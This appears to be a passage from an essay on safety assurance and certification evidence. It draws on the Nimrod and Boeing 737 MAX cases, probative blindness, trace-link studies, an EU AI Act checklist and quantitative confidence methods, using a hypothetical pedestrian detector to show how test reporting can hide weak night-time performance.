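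The proposed UN rules for automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combine these sources of evidence by requiring virtual, track and road tests, as well as monitoring after release. Track tests can mislead, as simulations can, for instance if the dummy pedestrian is easier to see than a real one. At a UN session in March 2026, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The drafts therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's documents, and accident investigators have found serious faults in such documents before.

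### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

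In the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted from a copy of the report's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The safety case's producers had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Among them was H73, the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

Anyone who had sorted the hazards in the file by status could have seen that much of the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But one of the fire risks came from a modification for in-flight refuelling, so flights before that modification were no evidence about that risk.

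British regulators now use the case for teaching. The military safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, draws on it in a chapter on common pitfalls, and the guide for inspectors from ONR, the nuclear regulator, has an appendix on the case's shortcomings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing had classified this hazard in its safety analysis and tested it in a simulator before the software contributed to two crashes. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly, and all 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

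Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) explains that this rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding promptly. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed manufacturers to assume that they would.

The simulator tests reproduced the tail movement that pushes the nose down, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the pilot's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. Unlike the test pilots, the accident crews had to handle several problems at once. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the additional alerts could affect pilots' responses.

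The detector company could easily make a similar mistake. The signal is supposed to return to fixed timing when the image is too dark. If testers check this by typing the "too dark" message into the controller, the signal will switch and the test will pass, but they won't have shown that the detector sends the message when it gets dark. To test that, they would have to cover the lens or wait for night.

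Some 737 MAX documents also no longer matched the design. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that some certification documents were never updated. The documents submitted to the FAA also didn't include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The review team found them so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

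*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the rules. The staff took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules were flawed. JATR was more cautious about whether the aircraft complied, but pointed out that rules can't cover every scenario in a complex system, so a system that meets all of them isn't necessarily safe.

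Neither aircraft used machine learning. Investigators also study systems that have already failed, so these cases show that an unsafe system can have extensive safety documents, but not how often that happens.

### Safety work that cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander explain this more generally in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They use "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people more confident than the knowledge gained justifies. An activity has probative value if it can change what people know about the system's safety.

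One way to apply this to the detector is to ask what result would have stopped the release. If Brandt, the safety manager, holds a monthly review where no answer could delay the product, the review can't reveal danger. It still produces minutes, signatures and a sense that somebody has dealt with safety. The same applies to a hazard form that engineers complete after the design is final.

The night test, V-32, did reveal danger, with 12 misses in 80 cases. The company lost that information when it combined the night results with the daytime ones. The way results are reported can therefore make a useful test useless to managers.

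The critique can go too far, because a review that finds nothing may still have had a good chance of finding something, and people can't judge it only by its result. The detector company could plant errors in the documents, as it can when testing reviewers, or ask testers to run V-32 on an old version of the detector that is known to perform poorly at night. If the old version passes, the test is too weak.

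### What the records are good for

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to find the aircraft's design flaws, and concluded that proper work on it would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. But a bad safety case can do harm if people treat the finished document as a reason to stop looking for flaws.

Writing down an assumption lets other people challenge it. Because Boeing had recorded its assumptions about pilots, the NTSB could compare them with the flight recorder data and identify the mismatch less than a year after the first crash. If Boeing had recorded only the rating "major", investigators would have had to reconstruct the reasoning from interviews.

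A structured argument can also show what is missing before anyone builds the product. Feakins and colleagues wrote one for a car controlled by voice through a language model, and marked the parts that lacked adequate evidence. For example, they found it unclear how a safety monitor would work, so they left that claim incomplete. Readers can see this gap immediately, whereas it would be much harder to spot in 50 pages of ordinary text.

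Records also make tests repeatable. If the company retrains the detector to work better at night, testers can run it on the same 80 cases and compare the results, but only if the file identifies the cases and the earlier software. They also need some cases that were not used in the retraining.

There is some direct evidence that trace links help engineers. In a 2015 experiment by Mäder and Egyed, 71 people did maintenance tasks on existing software, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The links showed which code belonged to which requirement. Nobody can match the parts of a neural network to requirements in this way, so the gain may be smaller for the detector.

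Rempel and Mäder (2017) studied 24 open-source projects and found that software with more complete trace links tended to have fewer defects. This doesn't prove that the links prevented the defects, because careful teams may both keep better links and write better code. Defect counts also include only reported problems. The missing limit on false alarms might never appear in them, because software that meets a poor requirement has no defect in the usual sense.

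Both results support keeping trace links during development. Neither tells an auditor that a fully traced product is safe.

### Turning the Act's duties into tests

The December 2025 paper *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* tries to connect the Act's broad duties with specific checks. It divides the duties into 11 areas, such as human oversight and technical documentation, and then into 48 smaller requirements with 66 checks. Some checks, called controls, examine procedures, safeguards or documents. The others test how the system or its data behaves.

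Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. A company could complete four fifths of the list without testing the detector. Some of the 13 tests, such as those on encryption and energy use, have little to do with finding pedestrians.

The only accuracy test in the paper's section on robustness is whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. If the detector gives 100 reports a confidence of 0.7, about 70 of them should be right. A detector could pass this test and still miss 15% of people at night, because it gives no score to a person it never reports. Another check, under technical documentation, is for performance evidence that people can trace to requirements, risks and the intended purpose. The signed report with the 99.1% figure might well satisfy this check.

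The paper presents its list as a starting point for each industry to extend with its own measures. For the crossing, the company could add separate miss rates for day and night, false alarms per hour on an empty street, and a test of the signal and detector together. The list deliberately leaves out ISO 26262, so a car maker would have to combine the list with that standard.

The paper applies the list to an AI system from the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers tested it with artificial attacks and heavy simulated traffic. The published table gives no detection rates, and it mixes completed work with instructions such as "Provide detection rate". An auditor who reads a similar table in a technical file should check which entries describe work that has already been done.

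### Putting a number on confidence

Several methods use a reader's confidence in each piece of evidence to calculate how much to believe the main claim of a long safety case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compared the work that three of these methods require.

One method assigns a probability to each claim. Suppose the claim that the detector is good enough depends on three others: that it works by day, that it works at night, and that the installed software is the version tested. If a reader gives each of the three a probability of 0.95 and treats them as independent, the main claim gets 0.95³, or about 0.86. A reader who has seen the night results might give the second claim 0.05, which lowers the total to about 0.05. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the second reader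 opened the test report and sorted the cases.

In the second method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, the reader records a verdict on each piece of evidence and, separately, how sure they are of it. This distinguishes weak evidence from evidence against a claim. Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, uses nine named levels from "reject" to "certain" and lets the reader write rules for combining them. For example, a rule could give the main claim the lowest level of any claim supporting it, so that excellent daytime results can't make up for bad ones at night.

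A safety case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take an estimated 13 hours of work with Certus, 14 with the probability method and 26 with Dempster-Shafer. These estimates assume that software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five items. Without defaults, Certus could require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the probability method.

Diemert and Weber estimated the hours with a model rather than by timing users. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. With 132 pieces of evidence, the five-minute judgements account for 11 of Certus's 13 hours. Dempster-Shafer takes about twice as long, mainly because it needs two five-minute judgements per piece of evidence. Someone who has just read a report could probably make the second judgement much faster.

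A reviewer can check in five minutes that someone signed the night report, but may need longer to notice that only 80 of the 2,000 cases were at night. If each piece of evidence took 15 minutes, the estimate for Certus would rise to about 35 hours, which is still modest for a product that people's safety depends on at hundreds of crossings.

The study measures effort and doesn't test whether the resulting confidence is right. To test that, researchers would need to take many systems with both a confidence score and a known safety record and check whether claims rated at 90% are true about nine times in ten. For very rare failures, that record could take decades to collect.
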